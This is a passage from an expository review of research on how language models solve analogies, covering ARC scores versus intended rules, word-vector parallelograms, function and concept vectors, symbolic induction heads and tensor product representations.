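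Chen and colleagues also built a system that proposes several possible sources, expands each into related concepts, writes a program for each idea and revises the programs that fail. It solved 9 of 17 tasks that they had chosen mostly because models rarely solved them directly. As with YARN, spelling out the abstract description seems to help, although more attempts without it might also have solved some of these tasks.

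### The right answer and the intended rule

All the ARC scores above count correct grids, but a solver can produce a correct grid using an unintended rule. The invented task with the middle cell is modelled on a real one, for which Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule that ignores position. The rule finds the colour numbers that appear least often and returns the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the invented version, this gives 5 for the first demonstration and 4 for the second, both correct. But for 3 9 6 it gives 6 instead of the middle cell, 9. In the real task, Claude's rule happened to match the intended rule on the test grid, so its answer counted as correct.

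Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid tasks, to study how common this is. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) groups the tasks by concept, such as "inside and outside", to test whether a solver has grasped each one. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that machines, including GPT-4, did far worse than people at the time. By 2025, o3 had caught up with people when it received the grids as text.

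Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rule along with each of 480 answers. They then classified the rules as intended, unintended (the rule fits the demonstrations but misses the concept) or incorrect. The people they compared had done the same tasks in an earlier study, from images. In the table, the models had text, a medium amount of reasoning and the ability to run code. The last column multiplies the first two:

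| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Correct grid and intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 44% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% to 92.8% | 54% to 68% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The ranges for people are wide because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for almost 19% of their correct grids. If none of those rules was the intended one, o3 did as well as people even in the last column. If they resembled the rules that could be classified, people were clearly ahead, at about 67%. Gemini's lead over Claude disappears once the rule also has to be right.

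Many unintended rules used the digits that stand for colours. In one task, where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the colours would break such a rule. Other rules substituted a different feature for the intended concept. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which worked for the examples but has nothing to do with depth.

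In a preliminary check of whether models depend on these labels, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and &. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public tasks of the original ARC fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. They suspect the model had adapted to the usual digits during training on ARC tasks, but the symbols may also be harder for it to process. The same change had made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance on digit matrices, so the effect seems to depend on the task or the model.

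Accuracy can also underestimate how well a model understands a rule. When the three models received images instead of text, o3 produced correct grids in only 29.2% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Many errors came from misjudging the size of the grid or the position of an object, so the models had often understood the rule but failed to see or draw the grid accurately.

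A stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. More than 90% of the grids that Beger and colleagues checked followed the stated rule, but a model could still state a rule it hadn't used to find the answer. When the models repeated a subset of the tasks three times, the classification of their stated rules stayed the same in all three runs for only about 55% of those tasks. People might also have used number shortcuts if they had received digits instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

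Even so, the results weaken the case for treating a high score on such tasks as proof of humanlike abstraction. An unintended rule can be as good as the intended one, and a computer scientist might well prefer Gemini's precise procedure to a vague remark about objects. But such a rule is a problem if it stops giving the right result when the colours or positions change.

### More tests of the same rule

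One remedy is to test each rule on more grids. A rule that gives the right grid for half of all inputs has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten (0.5¹⁰). Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new tasks on the same concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They tested openly available models, which may lag behind the best commercial ones. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

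If the model's errors had been spread randomly across all grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). The actual figure is much higher, so the model must have handled some rules reliably and others only in part. It was strongest on tasks about the centre of a grid (83%) and much weaker at ordering objects (40%), judging whether they are the same (36%) and counting (33%).

The tasks may also have too few demonstrations to narrow down the possible rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per task, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks. With 24, it did so in 58%, more than any of the language models. However, the language models were given only three demonstrations, and the small network was a different kind of network.

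*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) treats each ARC rule as a small skill and tests it in five ways, including producing the output grid and defining the rule as a working program. A model that has grasped the rule should succeed at all of these tasks, and failures would reveal gaps that correct output grids alone would not show.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations after the third demonstration. They measured how often two tasks that share a label had more similar activations than two tasks that do not, where chance is 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, this figure reached 73.4% when the label was the operation, such as moving or recolouring an object. In the same layer, it was 64.5% when the label was the concept, such as "inside and outside". The model's activations thus reflected the operation more clearly than the concept. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the activations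 to see whether the answers would change, so it remains open whether the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

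## How models represent relations as vectors

Mondorf and colleagues compared whole activations, which reflect many things about a puzzle besides its rule. A more specific idea is that a relation such as "capital of" has its own vector, which researchers could extract from one prompt and use in another. The idea began with simpler vectors that stand for single words.

### The parallelogram rule

A word vector is a list of numbers that a network learns for a word. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, and a word keeps the same list wherever it appears, unlike a token's activation. To solve a : b :: c : ?, the parallelogram rule takes the step from a to b and repeats it from c:

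d = c + (b − a)

The answer is the word whose vector lies nearest to d. Real word vectors often have hundreds of numbers, but two invented numbers per word are enough to show the method. Suppose France is at (1, 0), Paris at (1, 2), Japan at (4, 0) and Tokyo at (4.1, 1.9).

1. The step from France to Paris is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2).
2. Adding this step to Japan gives (4, 0) + (0, 2) = (4, 2).
3. Tokyo is about 0.14 away from that point, Japan 2 and Paris 3, so the answer is Tokyo.

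Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Cognitive scientists proposed the parallelogram model long before networks produced such vectors, as Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) made it famous in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, using vectors from a small language model. In their best-known example, king − man + woman gives a point very close to "queen". They also wrote 8,000 grammar questions, such as see : saw :: return : ?. With the largest vectors, the parallelogram model answered 39.6% of them correctly, whereas guessing among tens of thousands of words would almost never succeed. The network had only learned to predict words,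 so this result was surprising, as GPT-3's abilities were later, though to a lesser degree.

### Why the rule is weaker than it looks

Programs that apply the rule usually exclude a, b and c as possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed that restriction. The nearest word was then c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so the rule gave the right answer in at most 2% of cases.

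The restriction can make the rule look better than it is. If Paris is instead at (1, 0.1) and Tokyo at (4.1, 0.3), both capitals are close to their countries. The rule now gives (4, 0.1), and the nearest word is Japan. With Japan forbidden, the answer is Tokyo, but Tokyo was already the nearest other word to Japan before the rule was applied, so the relation between country and capital contributed little to the correct answer.

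In Linzen's tests on plurals, a program that ignored a and b and returned the nearest neighbour of c was right 70% of the time. A program that took the step in the wrong direction was still right 45% of the time. Linzen grants that a person would also rule out the input words, but ruling them out still makes a correct answer poor evidence that the step was right.

The rule's accuracy also varies by relation, ranging from 13% to 90% across 14 types of question in Linzen's main test. It was right 69% of the time when going from an American city to its state, but only 17% of the time when going from a state to a city. One likely reason is that many cities share a state, so the steps from different cities to their states cannot all be the same.

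Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested 98,000 questions on 40 relations and found that accuracy generally fell as the words' vectors lay further apart. They also noticed that barring the program from answering with a word in the question makes some questions impossible. The right answer to snow : white :: sugar : ? is "white", which is already in the question.

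The vectors may still contain the information despite these failures. Rogers and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered some of the missed relations by learning from many word pairs instead of one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) used different measures and found that several standard sets of word vectors represent relations consistently.

Opposites are a harder case, because no improvement in the vectors could make the rule work for them. If adding v turns "big" into "small", it must also turn "small" back into "big":

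big + v = small and small + v = big, so big + 2v = big and v = 0

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that adding a fixed vector to a word can't explain how models find antonyms. The same vector would have to lead from "big" to "small" and from "small" back to "big", which is possible only if it is zero and both words have the same vector. Language models name antonyms easily, so they must be doing something else.

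### How researchers extract a function vector

A prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" is also an analogy problem. The solved pairs are the source, "clean" is the target, and the model has to infer the relation. Todd and colleagues looked for the place where a model stores that relation, using this procedure:

1. They ran the model on many prompts that demonstrate one relation and kept those it answered correctly. For each attention head, they averaged its output at the last token.
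2. They shuffled the answers, as in "hot: small, big: cold, clean:", so that the pairs no longer demonstrated the relation.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer, "dirty". They repeated this for every head and averaged the effects over many relations.
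4. They selected the heads with the largest effects and added up those heads' average outputs for the relation in question. The sum is the function vector.
5. They gave the model a new word, such as "fast", with no examples. About a third of the way through the layers, they added the function vector to the activation of the last token and checked whether the model answered "slow".

The third step is a form of activation patching, and each head's score is

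effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues used only 10 of the 448 heads. (Function-vector heads overlap with the symbolic induction heads that the next section describes.)

The table gives average accuracy on six relations: opposites, capitals of countries, French translations, past tenses, plurals and capitalised words.

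| Model | One word, no examples | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J with function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B with function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only words that GPT-J already got right when given ten proper examples. The vector worked in place of the examples for 57.5% of those words, so the figure is not GPT-J's accuracy on all such problems.

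The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about what a word usually means, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

Adding the vector in the last layers had almost no effect, although it should have worked there too if it only moved one word's vector to another's. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. That would explain how a single vector can make the model produce opposites, since the later layers can change "big" and "small" in different ways.

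At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson found much the same thing by a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model examples followed by a dummy word, as in "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", and copied the activation at the last arrow. When they inserted this activation while the model processed "corn →" alone, the model could answer "yellow". The activation could not have contained the answer, because the model had not seen "corn" when it was copied. Across 18 tasks, this method preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, while the models without examples or a vector reached only 10% to 20%.

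Hendel and colleagues also tested a vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. The examples demonstrated "next letter", a task the model normally got right 92% of the time, but the researchers inserted the vector for "turn into a capital letter". The model then produced the capital letter in 77% of cases. For simple tasks like these, the model seems to compress the examples into a vector and then rely mostly on that vector.

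### Combining function vectors

The parallelogram rule returns here in a new form, with tasks in place of words. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to name the capital of the first (Rome). Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors to make one for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item (Paris):

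v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

With this combined vector and no examples, GPT-J was right 60% of the time. It reached 32% with ten examples of the task, and 15% with a function vector extracted from such examples. The method failed when the task was to translate the last item into French, where accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with ten examples. So the models sometimes represent "which item" and "what to do with it" as separable parts, but not reliably.

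These tasks are all simple, and most need only a one- or two-word answer. A function vector for "opposite" is much simpler than the system of causal relations that links the fortress story to the tumour problem. The experiments also don't explain how the model builds the vector or how later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described the mechanism as poorly understood, and conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

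### Does the vector stay the same in another format?

If a vector stands for the relation "opposite of" and nothing else, it should be the same whether the prompt is in English or French, and whether it asks for a word or offers a choice of answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, state this condition as

f(t(x)) = f(x)

where x is a prompt, f(x) is the model's representation of the relation, and t is any change that leaves the relation alone.

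Function vectors failed this test in two Llama 3.1 models. Vectors for opposites were similar in English and French, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group. In that group, the vector for "opposite of" was more similar to the vector for "category of" than to the "opposite of" vector from ordinary prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues therefore searched for heads differently, comparing each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format, and different when the relations differed. They call the sum of the top three heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between ordinary and multiple-choice prompts, so they are more abstract than function vectors, but not perfectly abstract.

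Concept vectors are much worse than function vectors at making a model perform a task. When the prompt contained no examples, function vectors for opposites produced the right answer in 58% of cases in the larger model, and concept vectors in 2%. The concept vector could also represent the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong, apparently because the model had represented the relation but failed to produce the right word.

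Opiełka and colleagues found no general vector for "previous" or "next". The best head scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as "opposite of". The larger model still named the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98% accuracy, so it did not need a general vector to do this.

The study links the missing vector to the trouble models have with scrambled alphabets. On Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string problems, the larger model scored 35% in the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved and 0% with ten or more moved. Its vectors for "next" also differed from task to task. The link is plausible but weak, because the letter-string prompts contained only one solved example, and the study found that with one example, even vectors for relations like "opposite of" grouped by format. The method also detects only representations that appear as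 similar directions, so the models may represent "next" in a way it would miss.

### Results from 2026

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a larger study, tested seven relations in four models from two families. For the same relation, function vectors from ordinary prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. The two types of vector also came from different attention heads, with no overlap among the top five in any model.

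One experiment shows what this difference does to a model's answers. The prompt gave Llama 3.1 70B three pairs of opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and finally the word "salty". Left alone, the model put a probability of 49% on the start of a French translation and 2% on "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites, taken from prompts in one of three formats:

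| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with function vector | Largest gain with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts promoted "su", the beginning of "sucré", a French word for "sweet", so it encoded the language as well as the relation. The one from multiple-choice prompts encoded the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts made a model more likely to give Spanish opposites when the prompt was in Spanish. Concept vectors seem to strengthen the relation while the prompt determines the language.

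This is good evidence that language models form fairly abstract representations of some relations, but those representations are not the main source of the answers. Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into another, which should favour heads that ignore format. The most influential heads again included function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads. A model can therefore solve these simple analogies with a representation closer to "opposite, in a multiple-choice question" than to "opposite".

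Changing the language seems to matter less than changing the type of question. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found that vectors taken from prompts that translate English into one language also helped models translate into others. A result from Opiełka and colleagues helps reconcile this with the "salty" experiment. They found that function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. The vectors may carry a general signal to use a foreign language rather than a signal for a particular one.

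*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 between vectors from five languages in one model, and 0.85 to 0.93 in another. Figures this high are hard to interpret on their own, because Opiełka and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B between function vectors from the same type of question, even though the prompts covered seven different relations.

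Low similarity between vectors can mislead too. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Vectors that worked in one wording mostly worked in the others. Once Nadaf controlled for the task, the similarity between two vectors explained at most about another 1% of the variation in how well they transferred. The study used a simpler kind of vector, the average activation with examples minus the average without them. Every prompt also contained a word that identified the task, so the vector did not have to supply the relation by itself. Even so, the result is a reason to give more weight to the "salty" experiment, which measured what the model did, than to the angles between vectors.

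It is unclear why a model would form concept vectors and then make so little use of them. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possibilities. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which apply it. Or the two sets of heads might work independently, with the concept vectors as a backup. Both sets lie in similar layers, which fits the second possibility slightly better, but the researchers did not test how the two sets interact.

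## The attention heads that carry abstract rules

A function vector represents a rule that a model has already inferred from its examples. Finding one doesn't show how the model infers the rule or turns it into an answer. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced both steps for one very simple kind of rule. They found three groups of attention heads. The first seems to replace tokens with abstract roles, the second to predict the next role, and the third to convert that role back into a token. The team included Taylor Webb, who had tested GPT-3 at UCLA.

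### Patterns of random tokens

Each prompt contains two complete patterns and an unfinished one, with a caret (^) after each item except the last in a row:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example | ptest | yi | ptest |
| Unfinished | ks | ixe | ? |

The answer is "ks", because both examples follow the ABA rule, in which the first and third items match. Under the other rule, ABB, the second and third items match, and the answer would be "ixe". The examples are the sources of the analogy, the unfinished pattern is the target, and the relation to carry over is "same as". Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, answered correctly 95% of the time. Choosing at random between the two items in the unfinished pattern would give the right answer half the time.

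The tokens are drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and the examples in a prompt have none in common. Associations between words don't help, since nothing in the model's training about "iac" or "ptest" makes "ks" a better answer than "ixe". The whole prompt is also very unlikely to have appeared in its training data. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) repeated the task with Yang and colleagues' list of about 72,000 tokens, and six tokens from a list that size can form roughly 10²⁹ prompts. But the format may well have appeared. Tables and computer code are full of rows that repeat an entry, and training on them could teach a general procedure for continuing such rows. Yang and colleagues wanted to find that procedure.

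Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The task also resembles copying, Marcus's favourite test for networks, because the third item always repeats an earlier one. But it only partly addresses his objection about rules outside the training space, because Llama had already learned a vector for every token in the task, and only the combinations were new.

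### Why literal copying fails

Researchers already knew of a simpler mechanism for continuing patterns, the induction head. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it as a head that copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, if a text contains "the general split the army" and later repeats "general", the induction head makes "split" more likely to come next. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has recorded, in the activation at "split", that the previous token was "general". The induction head's query at the second "general" matches that record, so the head takes information from "split".

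Literal copying does not work for the prompt above. The prompt ends in a caret, and the tokens that followed earlier carets are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but never "ks", the right answer. Matching a longer stretch doesn't help, because the "ixe" just before the last caret appears nowhere earlier. Under ABB, the right answer would be "ixe", which did follow the most recent earlier caret, so copying could sometimes succeed by luck. This may partly explain why Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Wessel tested, scored 57% on ABB after one example but only 17% on ABA.

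### Three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that the model applies the idea of an induction head to roles instead of literal tokens:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third item of each example with the items before it. At the second "iac", the query matches the key at the first "iac". In most heads the value would then carry information about the token itself. Here it mainly carries the token's position in the example, so the head marks the third item as "same as the first", or A. The same happens at the second "ptest".
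2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the last caret, where the model has to predict the missing item. They take information from the third items of the two examples, which both now have the mark A, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the prediction A to find the token with that role in the unfinished pattern. That token is "ks", and they copy it to the output.

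In an ABB prompt, the early heads mark the third items as B, and the retrieval heads fetch "ixe".

On this account, the model has two properties of symbol systems. A role is the same whichever token fills it, and it points to a token stored elsewhere, like a variable in a computer program. The last step also requires the model to have linked A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a vector for the role to the token's activation, as earlier research on other tasks suggests.

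The idea for the early heads came from the abstractor, a modified transformer designed to keep token identity out of the values. Llama has no such built-in restriction, so if its heads work the same way, they came to do so through training.

### The causal mediation score

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues used activation patching with prompts that separate a token from its role:

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished pattern | Answer |
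|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Other rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Same rule, last pair swapped (ABA) | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The original prompt and the ABB prompt both have the answer "ks", but "ks" has role A in the original and role B in the ABB prompt. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from the ABB prompt into the original. If the output represents the token "ks", the answer should stay the same. If it represents role B, the answer should change to "ixe", the second item of the original's unfinished pattern. Neither prompt has "ixe" as its answer, so a shift towards it cannot come from copying a finished answer across.

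The researchers identified symbol abstraction heads by patching at the third item of each example, and symbolic induction heads by patching at the last caret. To identify retrieval heads, they patched from the prompt with the swapped pair, where the role stays the same and only the token changes.

The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the predicted answer. It uses logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If L(y) is the logit of answer y before patching and L′(y) the logit afterwards,

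score = [L′(ixe) − L′(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ks" has a logit of 12 and "ixe" has 7 before patching, a gap of −5. After patching, "ks" has 9 and "ixe" has 11, a gap of +2. The score is the change in the gap, 2 − (−5) = 7. The patch takes "ixe" from about 1/148 as likely as "ks" (e⁻⁵) to about 7.4 times as likely (e²).

Scores for real heads were much lower. The strongest single heads in Llama 3.1 70B reached roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. A score of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. That would not change a confident answer, so the heads must work together.

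With 80 layers of 64 heads, some heads would score high by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore made 5,000 random shuffles of the gaps from before and after patching. They kept only heads that scored above a threshold set so that the probability of even one head in the whole model passing by chance was below 5%. Relatively few heads remained, and the three groups appeared in the predicted order through the layers.

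### What the heads attend to and represent

The heads' attention also matched the account. At the third item of an example, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. From the last caret, symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the examples, and retrieval heads attended to the item in the unfinished pattern that was the answer. For the first two groups of heads, the attention pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first.

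Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which roles and tokens varied separately. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if the token differs. The table gives the correlation between the similarities they observed and those that each possibility predicts:

| Heads | Similar when roles match | Similar when tokens match |
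|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two groups mainly represent roles and the retrieval heads mainly represent tokens, as the account predicts. The roles were somewhat clearer when the model answered correctly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation with roles was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on incorrect ones.

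The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads keep traces of particular tokens, so the roles they represent are not perfectly abstract. (The symbolic induction heads show fainter traces.) But on prompts whose tokens were not in its training data, a linear probe could separate A from B with more than 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the output therefore represents the role in the same way for different tokens.

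Some details fit less well. The keys of symbol abstraction heads should represent tokens, but their similarities matched the pattern for roles (0.62) better than the pattern for tokens (0.22). In a further test on four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads reflected an item's position in its row (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) more than the role of the item before it (0.33 and 0.29). The heads find the right place in earlier examples much like someone looking up the same column in earlier rows of a table. This method can handle more patterns than a rule about neighbouring items can, but the name "induction over symbols" somewhat overstates what it does.

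### Switching the heads off

To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues switched them off one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three groups. As controls, they switched off either the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers or heads chosen at random, and had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same drop.

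The controls rule out the possibility that just any comparable damage would have stopped the model from solving the task, but they don't show that the heads serve only this purpose, since removing a head also removes everything else it does.

### Relation to induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads are largely separate from ordinary induction heads. To measure ordinary induction, Yang and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and recorded how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Across all heads, the correlation between this measure and the symbolic induction score was only 0.13 in the first version of the paper and 0.11 in the later, extended version.

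The correlation with function-vector heads was much higher, at 0.82 in the first version and 0.86 in the extended one. Yang and colleagues conclude that these are "essentially the same set" of heads. That slightly overstates the result, because a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Also, when most heads score near zero, a few high-scoring heads can largely determine the correlation.

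Wessel tested the link directly in Gemma 2 2B. With no examples in the prompt, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector for ABA, multiplied by 25, raised this to 86%, whereas a random vector of the same length had no such effect. When Wessel also switched off the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. Switching off the symbolic induction heads instead lowered it only to 65%, and for ABB it made no difference. The vector can therefore largely replace the output of the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn it into an answer. This explains part of how later layers use a function vector in this simple task.

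Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the format of a question, even in Llama 3.1 70B. If symbolic induction heads produce those vectors, as the overlap suggests, their roles may be independent of the tokens but still depend on the format. The experiments with random tokens could not reveal this dependence, and the probe's 98% accuracy does not rule it out, because its test prompts had new tokens in the same layout.

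Other researchers see more continuity with ordinary induction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that induction heads, with help from heads that recognise the context, may explain how models predict many kinds of repeated pattern. It leaves open whether this explanation covers abstract relations such as those in ARC puzzles. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes heads in three small models that use a new item's class to find its label, and calls them, in effect, induction heads "keyed on a class". Symbolic induction heads may thus belong to a family of heads that apply a similar operation to different kinds of information.

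### More models and harder tasks

The first version of the paper covered one model, and the extended version covers 13 from four families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Given ten examples, all the models except those in the GPT-2 family solved the task almost perfectly, and they also had all three groups of heads. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no detectable symbol abstraction heads, although they had heads that met the test for the other two groups.

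Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only with enough weights or training data. The number of weights alone probably doesn't explain GPT-2's failure, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion and the smallest successful model has about 2 billion. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a model with only two layers learned abstract templates when its training consisted of them. GPT-2's training was therefore probably a bigger obstacle than its size.

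Llama 3.1 70B also solved letter-string problems such as [i j k] → [i j l], and word analogies based on opposites or synonyms. Given two examples, it was right 99.2% of the time when the last letter moved forward in the alphabet and 82.0% when the first letter moved back. Yang and colleagues scored the word problems by comparing only the right word with the word that the wrong relation would give. On these, the model scored 88.4% for opposites and 77.0% for synonyms. They again found heads of each type in early, middle and late layers.

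In the letter-string problems, the answer includes a letter that is not in the target, so retrieval cannot be the last step. The feed-forward networks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first fetches a letter, such as the y in [w x y], and then changes it to z. Later layers seem to apply function vectors in a similar way.

The word analogies are weaker evidence for a general mechanism. If the same heads handled every relation, heads that score highly for opposites should also score highly for synonyms. But for symbolic induction heads, the correlation between these scores was −0.63, compared with 0.54 between ABA and ABB and 0.57 between the two letter-string rules. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlation between opposites and synonyms was only 0.19. The strongest of these early heads scored about 0.06 for opposites and 0.14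 for synonyms, so each had little effect on its own. The model seems to go through similar stages for different relations but use partly different heads.

Wessel provides independent support for the mechanism in three smaller models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B). All three stages were already detectable with one example in the prompt, though Gemma got only 17% of ABA problems right. Copying activations from a ten-example prompt into the heads raised that to 88%. With no examples in the prompt, copying into 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while copying into random heads left it below 1%. Given the same two tokens, the model answered A or B depending on which rule the copied activations came from. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the signal in a mechanism already in the weights.

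Some copied activations came from prompts with entirely different tokens. For Llama's symbolic induction heads, accuracy on ABA problems was 83% whether or not the tokens differed. In Gemma, the copied activations had only 69% of their usual effect, and in Qwen about half. The roles are therefore close to abstract in Llama but clearly mixed with token information in Gemma and Qwen.

### Roles and fillers in GPT-OSS

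In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* relayed a Yale newsletter item about research by the linguist Tom McCoy. McCoy compared the way language models capture symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance. The item does not name the study, but its description fits *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies how the vectors inside a model represent structure, whereas Yang and colleagues studied the steps a model carries out.

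It starts from the problem that Holyoak illustrated with "dog bit man". If a sentence's vector were just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. In 1987, Paul Smolensky, one of the new paper's authors, proposed a remedy called the tensor product representation. It gives each word (a filler) and each position (a role) its own vector, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds up the results:

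representation = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ its role and ⊗ the multiplication. W and b are constants that stretch, rotate and shift the result. Leaving those aside, suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1):

| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

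The same words now produce different representations. A network could also store a separate vector for each pair of word and role, such as "cats as subject", but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that natural language would require far too many. For example, 50,000 words and 20 roles would need a million vectors, compared with 50,020 if each word and each role had its own vector.

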